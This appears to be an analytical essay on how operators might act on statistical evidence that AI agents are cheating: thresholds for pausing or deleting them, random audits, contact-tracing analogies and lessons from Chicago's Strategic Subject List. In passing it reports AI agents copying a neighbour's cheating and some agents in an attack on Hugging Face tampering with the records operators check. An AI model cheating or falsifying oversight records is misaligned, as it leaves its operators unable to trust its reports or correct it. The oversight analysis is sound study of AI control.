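Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. One simple argument for this view is that if a statistic and a witness are each right 95 times in 100, relying on either one harms five innocent people in every 100. Those five are no better off if the evidence against them was testimony rather than a statistic.

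*Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts already accept purely statistical evidence about harmful substances. Suppose a chemical raises the rate of a disease from 1 to 3 in 1,000. About two in three cases among exposed people are due to the chemical, but doctors may have no way to tell which ones. A court that required proof that the chemical caused a particular person's disease would then be unable to compensate anyone.

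Even so, the thought experiments are a poor model for most decisions about agents, because they assume that no further evidence exists. The operator of an AI agent can usually read its log, and may be able to replay the run without the neighbour's message. An operator that deletes five innocent agents it could have cleared with little effort cannot defend the deletion by saying that 95% was the best estimate available.

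It also matters whether the operator is taking a precaution or making an accusation. Enoch and colleagues note that nobody finds it suspicious to use statistics for some decisions about precautions or resources. Reading exposed agents' logs first is such a decision. Telling other operators that an agent is a cheat is more like telling Joe's employer that he is a thief, which Smith considers an injustice if the only evidence is the 99% figure. The agent's developer could lose customers over something the agent never did.

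### One agent or the model it shares

The objections to statistical evidence are much weaker if the operator is judging a model instead of one of its copies. If 44% of the copies that see a cheat go on to cheat, that is direct evidence about how the model behaves. The operator doesn't need to know which copies cheated before changing their instructions, retraining the model or no longer showing agents one another's code.

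Cheating by some copies does not make every copy guilty. Suppose each of 100 identical copies has a 44% chance of cheating, and 56 do not cheat. Those 56 had the same tendency as the others and may have been honest only by chance. Similarly, in Thomson's discussion of Tice, if Tice's pellets missed, that was just luck, but he still did not commit murder. The honest copies likewise did not cheat, so the operator has no reason to reject their finished work, but does have good reason to be careful about giving them another task with the same flaw.

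The choice of unit also changes the consequences of an error. Wrongly withdrawing a model can stop thousands of agents, while deleting one copy does little good if the next copy has the same tendency. If the problem came from something one agent read, the operator may only need to restart that agent with a clean memory. Doing so removed most of the effect in Vaid's experiments.

### The probability needed to act

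Let *p* be the probability that an agent is misbehaving. Let C_false be the cost of acting against an innocent agent, and C_miss the harm that follows if the operator leaves a misbehaving agent alone. If the action would prevent all of that harm, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_false and not acting has an expected cost of *p*C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)C_false < *p*C_miss

which rearranges to

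*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

A threshold of 50% treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) gives the example of a study that used this threshold to identify problem police officers, which implied that flagging a good officer was as bad as missing a problem one.

Suppose a missed cheat costs 10, in whatever unit the operator uses:

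| Response | Cost if the agent is innocent | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for its payments | 0.5 | 5% |
| Pause it | 1 | 9% |
| Remove it but save its state | 5 | 33% |
| Delete it permanently | 20 | 67% |

In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated. With these losses, that probability justifies pausing an agent but not permanently deleting it. Of 100 such agents, 56 are innocent, and pausing all 100 gives a total loss of 56, compared with 440 for ignoring the 44 cheats and 1,120 for deleting all the agents. Saving an agent's state before removing it, the third response, makes a mistake easier to undo, so it requires only half the probability of cheating that permanent deletion, the fourth, requires.

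Passing a threshold shows only that a response is better than doing nothing. At a probability of 80%, the expected loss is 8 from doing nothing, 4 from deletion, and only 0.2 from a pause that prevents the same harm. The operator should compare all the available responses, including further investigation. If reading a log adds a loss of 0.2 and always reveals whether the agent cheated, pausing and checking the 100 agents would bring a total loss of 76, and the operator could then delete only the 44 that cheated.

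C_miss should include only harm that the response would prevent. If a pause would prevent a fifth of the harm, C_miss falls from 10 to 2 and the threshold for a pause rises from 9% to 33%. If the agent has finished its work and can do no more damage, pausing it prevents no harm, however likely it is to have cheated.

The right value of *p* depends on which group the operator compares the agent with, a problem Enoch and colleagues set aside. In Vaid's experiments, 15% of agents that had seen a cheat but received one warning went on to cheat, which is still above the threshold for a pause on the costs above. Among those that had received two warnings, 2.5% cheated, which is below it. The figure of over 90% for long-standing board members in the Hugging Face attack would pass even the threshold for deletion, but it is known only in hindsight.

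Thomson also weighs two losses, the "mistake-loss" and the "omission-loss", but she uses them to decide how sure a jury must be that it has a guarantee of guilt. On her view, lower stakes can make weaker individual evidence acceptable, but they do not make a bare statistic the right kind of evidence. An operator could adopt a version of this rule by using the formula for temporary measures and requiring evidence of the agent's own conduct for permanent ones.

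### Who pays for a false flag

The operator sets the costs in the formula, but other people may bear them. If the operator pauses the agent that pays invoices, a supplier waits for money. Wrongly pausing a customer-service agent may leave a customer without a refund and keep other agents from finishing work that depends on it. Suppose a pause costs the operator 1 and its customers 4. The total of 5 gives a threshold of 33%, but an operator that counts only its own loss will pause agents at 9%. An operator may also undercount the cost of a miss, since an attack by its agents may mainly harm another company.

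The disruption from pausing flagged agents also isn't always proportional to their number. Pausing one of 20 interchangeable agents may hardly matter, but pausing all 20 stops the service. False flags often come in clusters, such as when one faulty software update triggers many of them, so an operator that assesses each pause separately can greatly underestimate the total disruption.

It is unsettled whether AI agents have interests that a pause or deletion could harm. An operator that is unsure can weigh this possible harm along with the others. An operator that pauses an agent and saves its state can correct a mistake later, which permanent deletion would prevent.

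### Exposure as a reason to test

Contact tracing uses association without treating it as guilt. Health workers ask an infected person whom they have met, then find those contacts and offer them a test. Contacts count as infected only if they test positive. For some diseases, health authorities also ask contacts to stay at home before they have a result. This restricts many healthy people, but only for a limited time and without accusing them of anything.

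An operator can do much the same. After confirming that an agent cheated, the operator can look up which agents read that agent's work, temporarily limit what they can do, and check their logs. If the operator finds nothing wrong, it lifts the limits. It should set an end date in advance, because a temporary pause that nobody reviews can become a deletion in practice.

Testing also stops one wrong flag from spreading through the network. Contact tracers normally wait for a contact to test positive before tracing that person's contacts. If the operator tests the six innocent neighbours of a wrongly accused agent and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, it will wrongly confirm 0.3 of them on average, and most searches will stop there.

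The comparison has limits. Unlike an infected person, who doesn't choose to be ill, an agent that reads a cheat can refuse to copy it. A check soon after exposure may also miss an agent that hasn't yet reached the task on which it will cheat. And agents may tamper with the records the operator uses as its test, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### What the unflagged agents are doing

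If an operator checks only flagged agents, it learns how many of its flags were right but not how many culprits it missed. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 agents had a cheating neighbour, checking only those 50 would find 22 cheats and miss 19 among the other 950. The operator's records would include only the cheats it had caught, so its recall would appear to be 100% instead of 54%.

The operator can estimate how many cheats the flags missed by auditing unflagged agents at random. If it checks 100 of the 950, it should find about two cheats, which suggests about 19 among all 950. This estimate is rough, since two in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%, or from 2 to 67 missed cheats. If the audit found none, there could still be up to about 28. Auditing a few agents every week would narrow the range, provided the rate of cheating stayed the same.

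Without random audits, a biased search can keep producing results that seem to justify the bias. Suppose two teams of 100 agents have ten cheats each, but the operator reads 80 logs from the first team and 20 from the second. It should find about eight cheats in the first and two in the second. If it then divides the next 100 checks in proportion to the cheats it found, it will again split them 80 to 20, and the first team will still look four times as bad, although the teams are equally honest. Reading the same number of randomly chosen logs from each team would correct the mistake.

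The person or program doing the audit should not know which agents the monitor flagged, because that knowledge could affect how it reads an ambiguous log. The audit must also be accurate. If it wrongly finds cheating in 2% of honest logs, it will report about as many false cases of cheating as real ones among the unflagged agents.

An operator that deletes every agent it expects to cheat loses the evidence that could show a flag was wrong. Where the possible harm is small, it could instead keep a random sample of flagged agents running, monitor them closely, and count how many cheat.

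### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago police began a pilot of the Strategic Subject List, which used associations to try to prevent shootings. Saunders and colleagues evaluated it for the research organisation RAND. The first version of the list scored people by their links to homicide victims. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them with someone who later became a victim, and a second-degree link if the connection ran through one more person. The model counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. It predicted who would become a victim, not who would kill. Police staff reviewed the scores, and on 26 March 2013 they put 426 people on the list.

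Links did help to predict who would be killed over the following year, but very few of the victims were on the list:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
| Linked to a victim but not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Arrest record but no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | About 2 million | 85 | Under 0.005% |

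Unlisted people with a link were about 12 times as likely to become victims as people with an arrest record but no link. Yet only three of the 405 victims were on the list, a recall of 0.7%, and 423 of the 426 people on it were not killed.

The police gave district commanders little guidance about what to do with the names on the list. Saunders and colleagues held 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies. They also watched 48 presentations at management meetings, and more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it.

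The police had refused to choose people at random, so Saunders and colleagues needed a comparison group to measure the effect of being listed. They took the 17,754 linked people who were not on the list and gave more weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest history, police contact and risk score. This weighting left the equivalent of 273 people. They then adjusted for remaining differences in risk score and second-degree links, but could not rule out differences that the police had not recorded.

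Being on the list had no detectable effect on a person's chance of being killed or shot. Homicides across the city dropped by about 3.9 a month when the pilot began, but the decline had started earlier. Saunders and colleagues found even larger drops when they repeated the analysis as if the pilot had begun in any of the previous six months.

Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as similar unlisted people to be arrested for a shooting, an estimate based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The police suggested that this was because they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the programme had provoked more shootings, but the records lacked a date for the shooting in four of the nine cases. Listed people also had more contact with the police, but this did not explain the extra arrests.

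The list may therefore have helped the police catch people who had committed shootings. But if detectives look at listed people first, they will catch a larger share of the guilty people on the list than of equally guilty people who are not on it, and those arrests will make the list seem more accurate than it is. The list of likely victims had become a source of suspects, and 417 of the 426 people on it were not arrested for a shooting that year.

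If those nine arrests caught all the guilty people and no one else, acting against everyone on the list would be worthwhile only if each wrongful action did less than about 1/46 as much harm as missing a shooter. An offer of help might meet that threshold, but repeated police attention might not. Saunders and colleagues likewise warn that false positives become a serious problem when the response is invasive or harmful.

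The police replied that RAND had tested an early version and that the programme had since "evolved greatly", according to Fortune (2016). The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This rate is much higher, but it includes victims as well as offenders, so it is not the share of listed people who shot someone.

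Associations continued to affect the scores. View From The Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* describes a young man who had never been arrested for a violent crime or possessing a gun, but was one of 153 people with the maximum score of 500. It cites South Side Weekly's reporting that a second step in the calculation adjusted a person's score based on their associates, including the records of people arrested with them.

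The Chicago police had abandoned the list and its successor, which had received $3.8 million in federal grants, by the time the city's Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). According to the ACLU of Illinois, the databases had covered more than 300,000 people. Community Resource Hub's summary of the advisory includes the concern that police may have treated people worse because of arrests that never led to a conviction. An arrest can be a mistake, so a score that relies on arrests can lead police to suspect someone again because they were wrongly suspected before.
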